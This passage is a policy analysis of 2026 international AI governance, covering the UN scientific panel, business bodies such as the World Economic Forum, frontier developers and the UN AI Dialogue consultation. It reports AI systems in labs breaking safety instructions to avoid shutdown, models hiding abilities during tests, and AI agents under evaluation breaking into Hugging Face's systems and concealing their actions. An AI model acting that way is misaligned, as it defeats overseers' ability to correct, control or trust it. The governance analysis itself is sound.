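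The panel worked fast, first meeting on 3 March and publishing its preliminary report on 1 July, with data up to May. At the launch, Maria Ressa said the members had written it together in about a month and a half. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, she called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre and the most contested findings need the most evidence. She also described it as the minimum that all of them agreed on, but the report's disclaimer claims only broad consensus and says that no member has to endorse every point.

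### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called AI agents "a governance step change" and put loss of control at the top of its list of their risks and opportunities. It wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory settings, AI systems had already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel said the risk grows as people give these systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately deal with models that hide their abilities or intentions.

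It also described how AI could make the problem harder by speeding up its own development. On a benchmark of AI research engineering, agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell at eight hours. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this feedback to accelerate progress, which would leave people less time to understand each new system before it helps build the next.

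Governments usually answer such worries by promising human oversight, but the panel finds that nobody has yet turned oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure, with clear expectations about who intervenes and what they can reverse. Adding a person at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel would rather assign people to uncertain cases, ethical judgements and results that no machine can check. These findings suggest that states still have to define the human oversight promised in the Compact before it can answer those worries.

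The panel's main complaint about safeguards is that outsiders cannot check them. The companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluations themselves, and government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Several leading developers now hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each sets its own thresholds, without external verification. Developers have the most ability to limit misuse of proprietary models, though the panel judged even this "currently insufficient", and they have almost no ability to limit misuse of open-weight models. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

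The third large subject is inequality between countries. The panel broadened the usual definition of the AI divide, a lack of access, to include a lack of capacity to influence how AI develops. A country may have many users and still be unable to inspect or adapt the systems they rely on. The panel said several measures could help, including national or regional AI safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators and a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed.

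The panel insists it makes no recommendations. Bengio explained at the launch that recommendations would politicise the work and damage its scientific role. But the panel went slightly beyond description when it wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

### How it differs from a safety-only assessment

The panel sorted its findings into seven domains, from the science of AI to culture and child safety. Loss of control appears under "security, systems and environmental implications", which also covers water use and electronic waste, and again in the chapter on governance. The *International AI Safety Report* has a much narrower purpose. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition was meant to set out a science-based understanding of the safety of advanced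 AI. The 2026 edition concentrated on frontier risks.

The wider scope lets the panel weigh risks against benefits, which a safety report has less reason to do. The panel cites an AI tool that helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. But the wider scope also means less depth. Casper and Mindermann discuss which technical methods might keep an AI agent under control, whereas the panel mostly establishes that existing methods are inadequate.

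The two also differ on biological weapons. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but it listed the extent of the risk from non-state groups as a gap in the evidence. Casper and Mindermann think a major AI-assisted attack may be possible within months or years. These positions are compatible, since a risk can be both near and poorly understood, but they would convey different degrees of urgency to a minister. The panel also leaves out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

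The two reports largely agree on loss of control, but they should not count as independent confirmations. Bengio leads both, and the panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including for its account of alignment risks. The panel is a much more varied group, appointed by the General Assembly, so its endorsement makes governments outside the West more likely to adopt the warning as their own.

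### The panel's first brief

In July the panel announced plans for short briefs on pressing issues, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel devoted its first brief to that incident instead.

Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety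 instructions and conceal what they do.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it defined loss of control loosely, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". An incident like the one at Hugging Face, which people did stop, could therefore come close to meeting the panel's definition but fall far short of the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Officials comparing the two should check the wording before concluding that the scientists have changed their minds.

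The panel published the brief on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. According to the brief, AI safety may no longer concern only how companies govern themselves, but also the collective security of states. Security carries much more weight in the UN than capacity-building does, but the panel has no say in whether governments accept AI safety as a security issue.

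### The United States, China and the UN

The United States objects more to the UN's role than to the development agenda. In August 2025 it let the resolution on the scientific panel and the AI Dialogue pass by consensus. Six months later, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the panel's members, and an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

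In Geneva the US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Many development ministries would agree with the first two. The US also promotes growth through Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. At a Pax Silica summit in June, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, and the initiative itself had 24 signatories by the end of the meeting. The US does address frontier risk, but at home and by agreement with companies. Under a voluntary scheme that President Trump also set up in June, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

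China supports the UN panel and is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents the organisation as a way to help other countries build their own capabilities. China has also released an action plan that covers computing, open technology and "security governance", among other areas.

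Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several specialists pointed out that no Western and few African countries had signed, and described the organisation as an exercise in optics without clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. These remarks were anonymous and made days after the signing, so they are first impressions at best. The specialists disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers will take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, but agreed that the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese law.

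The camps are less clearly divided than the rivalry suggests. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the AI Dialogue, joined Pax Silica about ten days before the meeting in Geneva. So did Germany, which helps fund the UN panel. Still, both powers offer partners technology and investment, and neither makes its offer conditional on limits for frontier developers. A government that wanted such limits would probably have to seek them through the UN, but the United States disputes that the subject belongs there.

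### The case for putting access first

For most governments, the most immediate AI problem is that they cannot get good systems or cannot judge the ones they get. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. If a rule required such assessments, regulators in these countries could not carry them out, and the models would be ones built abroad.

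Governments also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A decision in Washington can interrupt a hospital or tax office that runs on such a model. In February, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries' "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' account of the vote.

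Supporters of this agenda acknowledge that access alone is not enough. The Indian eye-screening programme saved patients' sight because an existing network of clinics could treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it underperformed in a later assessment without it. A tutoring system that gave guided hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a July press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

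Capacity also makes AI safer by helping local regulators find risks that developers abroad may miss. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safety team in San Francisco is unlikely to test for an East African scam that involves mobile money and a local language, but a trained regulator in Nairobi might.

McNeil objects that the UN's version of this agenda may deepen the dependence it is meant to end. Poor countries would need private investment and expertise to build AI infrastructure, and much of both would come from the large companies that already dominate the field. The panel recognizes this problem and suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool their data, money, computing power and talent.

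Safety researchers have a different reason for doubt, which is that capacity-building alone gives developing countries no authority over frontier AI. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, and those companies make most of the decisions about safeguards and release. The regulator in Nairobi could catch the scam but could not stop a developer in California from releasing an agent that nobody can control, and the panel warns that a local failure could spread across borders. Developing countries have fewer resources to limit the damage, so they have a strong interest in how frontier AI is developed and released.

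## What do business-led bodies put first?

Business-led bodies with a broad membership mostly put adoption first. They want more companies to use AI, and they value governance because it gives managers and customers enough trust in AI to use it. Frontier AI developers are a separate case. Safety researchers worry most about these developers' systems, and in 2026 some of the developers publicly backed stricter rules than most business associations want.

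### Who pays for the World Economic Forum, and who runs it

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss non-profit foundation. Nearly 3,000 leaders from more than 130 countries came to its 2026 meeting in Davos, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). The Forum has no authority over these leaders, so its influence comes from choosing what they discuss and whom they meet.

Companies supply most of the World Economic Forum's money. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* gives revenue of 468.5 million Swiss francs for the year to June 2025, of which 286.7 million, or 61%, came from partnerships and membership. That share was 76% four years earlier, when the Forum recorded no participation fees, but partnership and membership revenue has since grown by 19%. The Forum had 845 partners in June 2023, according to *Our core functions*, and a record 973 by 2026.

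Business people also hold most seats on the board of trustees. After the interim chair resigned in August 2025, 16 of the 27 remaining trustees held senior posts at companies or investment firms. The others included the heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, the president of Singapore and Rwanda's technology minister. Laurence Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche now co-chair the board.

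None of the 27 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Marc Benioff of Salesforce was probably the closest to AI development. Most of the others ran banks, manufacturers, investment firms and consultancies, which are more likely to buy AI or advise on it than to build a frontier model. An agenda that suited them would naturally start with how to use AI well.

The World Economic Forum's trustees do not write its reports, however. Managers run the Forum's daily work, and internal teams review projects and check whether partners are suitable, according to its *Financial statements*. The board's composition is therefore a reason to expect certain priorities, but the reports are better evidence.

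### From "Governance Alliance" to "Global Alliance"

The World Economic Forum (2023) launched its AI Governance Alliance on 15 June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, to give practical advice on designing, developing and deploying generative AI responsibly. Executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM welcomed it, though they had different hopes. Nick Clegg of Meta wanted powerful technologies developed openly, "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley", while Gary Cohn of IBM spoke of ethical guardrails and policy frameworks.

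Three workstreams each published a paper at Davos in January 2024, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes:

- The group on safe systems proposed a framework for dividing responsibility over a model's life cycle and managing risks before they cause harm.
- The group on responsible applications advised companies on how to choose uses for generative AI and introduce them into their organisations.
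- The group on governance and regulation compared national approaches and argued for international coordination and standards, so that rules would not fragment.

The Forum's announcement led with access for developing countries, including better data, more computing power and models adapted to local needs, rather than with any of these. On access, the alliance sounded much like the UN, and ministers from Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the message.

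Safety was part of the early discussions. When 118 members met in San Francisco in May 2024, the safe systems group discussed misuse of AI agents and disruption to society, and asked for "verifiable honesty" and audits after the event. The governance group proposed an international "sandbox" for trying out rules before countries adopted them. But the applications group ended by stressing that industries needed to govern themselves while the technology and regulations were still changing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence*.

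The alliance then had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations. It has since grown, but the World Economic Forum's figures conflict. *About the AI Global Alliance* gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while *AI Global Alliance* gives more than 1,200 members and 600 organisations.

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the alliance also replaced "Governance" in its name with "Global". It now says its purpose is to drive the worldwide adoption of AI that is transparent, accountable and aligned with society's needs. Its three workstreams have become seven tracks. One deals with regulation, and another brings together chief scientists and AI producers to develop technical guardrails for advanced systems. The other five cover AI in established industries, "AI-first" companies, national competitiveness, energy, and an award for successful uses of AI.

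The alliance's new name fits what it now produces, though the change of name could be just branding. The change of emphasis began before the renaming. In January 2025, the alliance was already publishing papers on AI in individual industries and on regional competitiveness.

### How the reports come about

The Forum writes most of its AI reports with a consulting firm. It has sometimes called the firm a "knowledge partner", as it did with IBM for the 2024 papers. Accenture also worked on those papers. The alliance published ten reports between September 2025 and June 2026, each co-produced with a consulting firm, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*.

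| Published | Report | Consulting firm | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* | Accenture | Turning principles of responsible AI into practice |
| November 2025 | *AI Agents in Action*, first report | Capgemini | Classifying and evaluating AI agents |
| December 2025 | *From Paradox to Progress* | Accenture | AI's effects on energy systems |
| January 2026 | *Proof over Promise* | Accenture | Expanding the use of AI in companies |
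| January 2026 | *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* | Bain & Company | National investment in AI |
| March 2026 | *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* | Accenture | Moving from pilots to core business |
| May 2026 | *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* | Bain & Company | Domestic ownership and foreign partners |
| May 2026 | *AI Agents in Action*, second report | Capgemini | Authorising AI agents |
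| June 2026 | *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* | Accenture | Reorganising work around AI |
| June 2026 | *The AI-First Operating System* | Kearney | New business models |

Members of the alliance's safe systems group contributed to the second report on AI agents, for example, through meetings, workshops and long interviews. The head of Capgemini Invent, Capgemini's consulting arm, signed the foreword with two Forum executives. According to a disclaimer, the Forum endorsed the process, but the conclusions do not necessarily represent its views or those of its members. Such a report can therefore be cited as the work of the Forum and Capgemini, but not as the opinion of 973 partners.

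Consulting firms are worth asking because they know a lot about how companies introduce new technology, but they also earn money by helping companies do it. Accenture and Bain each had a senior figure among the Forum's trustees. The firms also gain publicity. Capgemini's *AI safe systems and technologies* lists the first agents report among the key publications of its partnership with the Forum. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but a firm that sells AI projects is unlikely to propose a report on which AI systems should not be built.

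### What the reports ask for

The reports put successful adoption first and present responsibility as a means to it. *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, by the World Economic Forum and Accenture, describes responsible AI as "far from a constraint" and says it helps innovation to grow. The report estimates that less than 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into practice. Of the five main recommendations in the Forum's *Proof over Promise*, the first is to make AI a strategic capability across the company, and the last is to build in responsible practices and adjust human oversight.

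Most of the work the reports recommend would fall to managers at companies that use AI. The two reports on sovereignty instead advise whole economies on where to invest and when to rely on foreign partners. None of the reports' advice is binding, though a company can make it compulsory for its own staff.

Business-led bodies focus on the near term. *AI Agents in Action* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and Capgemini, reports that 82% of executives plan to adopt AI agents within one to three years, while most organisations are unsure how to evaluate or manage them. Their later report recommends that a company's first uses take only weeks to set up.

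The Forum's summaries of the ten reports do not mention engineered pandemics, loss of control or limits on developing frontier models. The full reports may cover these topics, so their absence from the summaries is evidence only of what the Forum emphasises. The omission also partly reflects a division of labour, since a supermarket chain, for example, has no say in how OpenAI trains its models.

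### Permission for an AI agent

The most detailed safety advice is in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026). The Forum and Capgemini argue that companies increasingly understand what an AI agent can do but struggle to decide what to let it do. They propose a written record for each use, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It lists the agent's task, the systems and data the agent can reach, the controls on it, the evidence that it works, the people accountable for it and when they must renew its permission.

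The scheme depends on distinguishing autonomy from authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, and authority is what it has permission to do, such as reading a file, sending a message or making a payment. A shop might give an agent considerable autonomy by letting it choose how to investigate a customer's complaint, but limit its authority by requiring a person to approve any refund above 50 dollars.

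Before a company gets that far, it should ask whether it needs an agent. If people can specify every step in advance, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. If they can state the goal and the constraints but not the steps, an agent may be suitable. The company should start with tasks where mistakes have small consequences and staff can reverse them, and give the agent more authority only when there is evidence that the agent performs well.

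Each responsibility also goes to particular people. The owner of the deployment is accountable for the outcome, engineers build the controls, legal and risk staff approve the delegation, and supervisors intervene when the agent reaches a limit. This is more specific than most intergovernmental promises of "human oversight". A company that filled in such a profile properly would provide some of the measurable oversight that the UN's scientific panel found lacking.

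The Forum and Capgemini also recognise that many of a company's agents may run on the same underlying model, so one flaw in the model could affect all of them at once. No single profile can contain that risk, and the two organisations conclude that the company should authorise and monitor each deployment separately. Safety researchers would add that someone should check the model for such flaws before its developer releases it.

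Companies that adopt the Forum's advice could prevent many smaller accidents, and careful limits on access might contain a misbehaving agent. But the advice takes effect late in a system's life, and some of the most serious risks arise earlier. At the time of the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved, so no customer had written a profile for them.

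### The Forum's own survey of global risks

For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked people how severe 33 global risks would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Over two years, respondents were far more worried about misinformation, which ranked second, and cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth.

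The World Economic Forum surveyed its network of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society, so the results do not reflect the views of companies alone. It collected 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. The rankings follow the average severity scores from the 1,105 of these respondents who rated at least one risk on a scale from one to seven.

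Some people in the Forum's network see AI as a serious risk before 2028. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The World Economic Forum reported that AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers, or about 50 people. A question that allows only one choice can reveal a small, very worried group that an average score might hide.

Readers also cannot tell from the ranks how likely a disaster is, or what kind it would be. "Adverse outcomes of AI" covers effects on jobs, society and international security, so people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect loss of control would both give it a high score. Another item, "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", rose only from 33rd to 25th. The Forum discusses it mainly in connection with quantum technology, and it is not about frontier AI despite its name.

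The gap shows that respondents expected AI to become much more harmful, relative to other dangers, sometime between 2028 and 2036. This fits safety researchers' concerns better than it first appears, because a catastrophe in 2029 would fall outside the two-year period but inside the ten-year one, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study were asked about risks up to 2030. The Forum also ran its survey before the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, which gave people a reason to expect trouble sooner.

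A company can reasonably focus on the problems it expects this year. Governments have less excuse to wait, because treaties and testing institutes take years to set up. If AI is among the five most severe risks of the decade, governments have to start working on rules for it while it still ranks 30th.

### Chambers of commerce and the OECD's business committee

The International Chamber of Commerce represents companies of all sizes in most industries. Business at OECD is the committee through which national business federations advise the OECD. Both put much of their effort into promoting wider adoption of AI, the free movement of data between countries and voluntary standards. CCIA asked the UN for broadly the same things.

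These requests come from the practical problems of operating across borders. A manufacturer with factories in five countries may want to train one maintenance system on data from all of them. If two of the countries don't allow the data to leave, the company has to build separate systems or leave those countries out. A voluntary international standard would spare the company five separate safety tests and let it make exceptions where the procedure doesn't fit.

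Safety researchers also favour common standards, but voluntary standards do little about the competitive pressure to skip expensive tests. If a company skips one for a maintenance system, its customers and insurers may soon punish it, but they cannot do so when the harm falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

### Frontier AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a month after the World Economic Forum launched its alliance. The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller than the alliance and has a narrower focus, the safety and security of the most capable models. Its members work on methods for testing these models and share information about threats, so its agenda is closer to that of safety researchers than to that of a chamber of commerce.

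Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further in 2026. Both endorsed a letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out his own position in an essay in September, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Meta disagreed, so even the few companies that can build such systems don't share a single position.

A company gives up little by endorsing a letter, but a mandatory rule could delay its products. How much such a rule would change depends on details such as who does the testing and whether the testers can stop a release.

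### Real concern or advantage over rivals?

The developers may sincerely hold this stance. Their staff see the results of safety tests before anyone else, and several companies have held back models or added safeguards without being legally required to. A worried company has good reason to want rules that bind its competitors too.

The other explanation is that rules would protect the companies already in the lead. A large developer can afford a department to deal with regulators, but a start-up may not be able to. Limits on open-weight models would weaken competitors that give their models away. Slowing everyone down would also tend to keep the current leaders in front.

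The same suspicion applies to Meta. It has released many open-weight models, so strict rules on them would hurt its business more than Anthropic's. Clegg's praise for open development in 2023 may have been sincere, but it also suited the company. An observer can't judge which side is right about the danger from self-interest alone.

Anthropic's record shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. In 2023, the company pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it weakened that pledge. It may have done so because the pledge became expensive, or because a lone pause achieves little when rivals carry on, which would also explain why Anthropic wants common rules. Both explanations fit the facts, so the episode is weak evidence about motives. It is much stronger evidence that governments cannot rely on a voluntary pledge, even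 from a company that talks about risk more than most.

Better evidence would come from cases where concern about safety and commercial advantage favor different policies. Suppose a legislature proposed independent tests, with a regulator who could block a release. A company mainly concerned about safety should support the proposal even if its own model would be tested next. It should also accept cheaper procedures for small developers whose models pose little danger, since high costs for them would reduce competition without reducing the risk much. A company that mainly wanted an advantage would prefer tests it already passes, thresholds it sets itself and fixed costs that fall hardest on newcomers.

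A change in a company's position in the race would also help show why it supports limits on AI development. A general slowdown helps the leader keep its lead but reduces a trailing company's chance of catching up. If a developer still supports the same limits after a rival overtakes it, concern about safety becomes a more likely explanation than self-interest.

The public evidence so far is mixed. Holding back a finished model costs a company money, which makes it more convincing than a letter, although the company may also be trying to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. But developers still choose their own risk thresholds, as the UN's scientific panel noted. The most useful evidence would be the amendments companies request to a particular bill, because they then have to say which duties they would accept.

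## What did each group answer when the UN asked them all the same questions?

Governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, but respondents who chose the same theme often meant different things by it. CCIA, for example, counted safety among its priorities because people are more willing to adopt AI that they trust. Two months after the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs listed four areas where views were converging. The list featured capacity-building prominently and omitted the control of frontier AI.

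### How the consultation worked

General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 kept military AI out of the AI Dialogue's seven themes, but Guterres raised it in his opening address in Geneva. According to the United Nations' account of the session, he talked about "killer robots" and about AI chips for civilian use that end up on the battlefield.

The co-chairs wrote on 18 March 2026 to ask for proposals on the meeting's themes and structure, according to the inputs from South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Respondents answered a common questionnaire, which in CCIA's copy has eleven questions, ten of them open, with up to 300 words for each answer. Among other things, the UN asked what would make the meeting a success, which voices were missing from global discussions and which existing initiatives it should build on. With more than 1,500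 submissions, the open answers could have run to over four million words. The UN publicised the results of only the remaining question, which respondents answered by ticking a few options.

That question listed the seven themes and asked which "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could select up to four. Their answers therefore show where they want to act, which depends on their job as well as on what they worry about. A telecommunications ministry in a country without AI developers can start training engineers next year but can do very little about a frontier model in California. It might select capacity-building even if its minister thought loss of control was the greater danger.

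### What the ranking can show

The ranking comes from the ITU's press release, which gives no counts. News sites such as IT-Online reprinted the same text, so they don't confirm the ranking independently. The UN does not appear to have published a table of the answers by group, so outsiders cannot check how many governments replied or how far capacity-building was ahead.

The size of the lead matters a lot. Suppose 100 governments replied and 80 ticked capacity-building as a priority. The ITU could truthfully report that governments put capacity-building first whether 78 or only 30 of them also ticked safety. A negotiator seeking support for rules on frontier AI would have much better prospects if 78 had.

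This example assumes that the UN simply counted how many respondents ticked each theme. The ITU did not describe its method, but this is the most likely one because the questionnaire did not ask respondents to rank their choices. Someone who used all four ticks and chose at random would tick any given theme 57% of the time, so even majority support for a theme is weak evidence that people feel strongly about it.

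According to the ITU, "most" of the other groups ranked safety first. At least one must therefore have ranked another theme first, and that theme can't have been capacity-building, because only governments chose it. The ITU didn't name the group or the theme. It said two other themes also ranked high overall: transparency, accountability and human oversight, and the social, economic and cultural implications of AI.

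The respondents also chose themselves, and an organisation could answer only if it heard about the call and had someone free to respond. Even if all 193 UN member states had sent one submission each, they would have made up only about 13% of the total, so any ranking of all the submissions together would mostly reflect the views of companies, academics, campaigners and private individuals.

Self-selection also weakens the evidence for the only consensus the ITU reported, that the process should continue. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for this, but people who wrote to the AI Dialogue were always likely to want another one.

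The UN could fix much of this before the next meeting by publishing the counts and asking respondents to divide ten points among the themes. The points would distinguish a strong preference from a fourth choice.

### Why a trade association ticked safety

CCIA ticked the maximum of four options: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity-building; the social and economic implications of AI; and interoperability. A simple count of ticks would show the same support for safety from CCIA as from an institute that studies loss of control.

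CCIA called safety "foundational to the adoption and scaling of AI technologies" because users have to trust AI before they adopt it widely. It discussed reliability and robustness, and credited companies with investing heavily in both. When the UN asked which issues the seven themes had missed, CCIA named adoption.

Encouraging adoption is a reason to care about safety, and it covers many ordinary failures. For example, a bank will not keep a chatbot that invents interest rates. The reason is weaker for dangers that users cannot see. Customers cannot tell when a model hides its abilities during tests, so this flaw may not hurt sales until long after release. It is also hard to justify a test that delays adoption by six months if safety matters because it helps adoption.

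CCIA regarded human rights and human oversight as part of AI safety but ticked neither theme, possibly because it had already ticked as many as it was allowed.

CCIA was clearer about regulation. It wanted the AI Dialogue to share evidence "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". For national laws, it recommended concentrating oversight on higher-risk applications and building on existing rules for industries such as finance and cars. That approach suits a system that approves loans or steers a vehicle, but it fits a frontier model badly because the same model can power thousands of harmless applications and one catastrophic one.

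CCIA also opposed laws that force companies to disclose source code, partly for cybersecurity reasons. The UN's scientific panel found that outsiders cannot check developers' safeguards. CCIA's position is compatible with that finding, because independent testers can examine how a model behaves without seeing its code. CCIA did not say whether it would accept mandatory tests of that kind.

### What would make the meeting a success

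Other respondents wanted the AI Dialogue to produce quite different things. They include three civil society coalitions: the Global South Alliance (*GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026*, 2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum (2026) and the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, also replied. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international network on freedom of expression and privacy, published their answers together (CCG and GNI, 2026).

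| Respondent | What it wanted from the AI Dialogue |
|---|---|
| CCIA | Collections of good practice and examples of successful adoption, with a check on progress before the 2027 meeting |
| OECD | Discussions grounded in measured evidence, for example on investment, jobs and incidents, and in up-to-date definitions |
| Global South Alliance | Funding for capacity-building, a way to track the money, and coordination between the many forums on AI |
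| Global Digital Justice Forum | Recognition that countries have different degrees of responsibility, and protection for indigenous and local knowledge |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition | Work on AI practices that breach human rights law, and guidelines for companies' human rights checks |
| CFG | An intergovernmental expert group to agree common methods for auditing AI systems |
| CCG and GNI | A working model of how civil society can take part in a meaningful way |

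None of these requests would by itself limit what a frontier developer can train or release. CFG comes closest to the safety researchers' concerns. It wanted to organise all seven themes around how much autonomy an AI system has in relation to its users and whether anyone governs that autonomy. CFG calls the difference between the autonomy the law allows and what a system exercises in practice the "autonomy gap", and argues that it is measurable.

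For example, a law might allow a welfare office to use AI only for recommendations. If staff approve every recommendation within two seconds, the system is in effect making the decisions, and an auditor could show this from the office's records. The same idea could apply to an AI agent that exceeds its permissions, but the auditor would have to rely on logs that the agent might be able to alter.

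The Global Digital Justice Forum took its main principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", from climate agreements. Under this principle, all countries share responsibility for a problem, but those that did the most to cause it, or are most able to solve it, should do more. The forum applies it to "extractivism", a term critics of the digital economy use for companies taking data, labour and minerals from poorer countries while most of the profit goes elsewhere.

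Safety researchers could use the same principle. Applied to frontier AI, it would put the heaviest duties on the few countries where developers train the most capable models. China would be a difficult case because it negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change set emission targets only for developed countries. A similar exemption for AI would cover China, which produced the second-largest number of notable models in 2025.

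The Global Digital Rights Coalition also agreed in part with safety researchers. It said the AI Dialogue should take existing work into account, including that of national AI safety institutes and the UN's human rights bodies.

No submission centred on catastrophic risk seems to be public, although there may well be some among the 1,500. This makes the comparison lopsided, because the submission in which Bryson told the UN to leave aside existential threats from AI itself is public. The published answers therefore cannot show how many of the people who ticked safety were thinking of a catastrophe.

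### What the themes missed, and who was missing

Answers to the open questions showed disagreements that the tick-box answers did not. CCIA named adoption as the issue missing from the themes. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) instead named the concentration of power. It argued that a few companies control the computing power, data and underlying models, and that this control shapes market access, the direction of innovation and governance norms.

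CCIA and IHRB describe the same industry, but CCIA sees wider use of its members' products as the way countries will benefit from AI, while IHRB sees wider use of products from so few suppliers as part of the problem. In IHRB's view, rules that only made AI easier to adopt could make that problem worse. A government could accept both arguments and look for ways to spread AI without depending on a handful of companies, but it would need to spend money on alternatives.

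Respondents also disagreed about whose voices were missing. CCIA named small and medium-sized companies, which suffer most when every country has different rules. It added that larger firms also need to take part because they supply the infrastructure that smaller ones use. The Global South Alliance asked the UN to distinguish civil society organisations carefully from other "non-state stakeholders", such as large companies, because these groups do not have equal power, access or influence.

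Companies would help choose the meeting's topics if they took part on an equal footing with governments, as CCIA wants. Separating civil society from business, as the alliance wants, would let the UN reserve time or seats for groups that cannot afford to send a delegation.

Three days before the Geneva session, the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for an approach to AI that is led by the Global South, is based on human rights and development, and respects the planet's limits. The two coalitions therefore wanted developing countries to decide what kind of AI they get, not just to use more of it.

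### From seven themes to four discussions

In Geneva the seven themes became four discussions. The United Nations grouped them as follows:

- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- gaps in capacity, together with open-source software, open data and open models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with interoperability
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and human oversight

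Only one theme, the implications of AI, had its own discussion. Most groups outside government had ranked safety first, but it was among the themes that shared a discussion.

The grouping also split the subject of control. The third discussion covered whether a system is safe, and the fourth covered whether a person can oversee it. A delegate could have asked in either one whether anyone could shut down a runaway AI agent, but neither was mainly about that question.

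IISD's report on the call for inputs shows that the co-chairs had already drafted four clusters while the UN was still collecting submissions, so the ranking did not produce this arrangement. The UN described the clusters as proposals, which means the answers could in principle have changed them, but at least one request, CCIA's to treat interoperability separately from safety, had no effect.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

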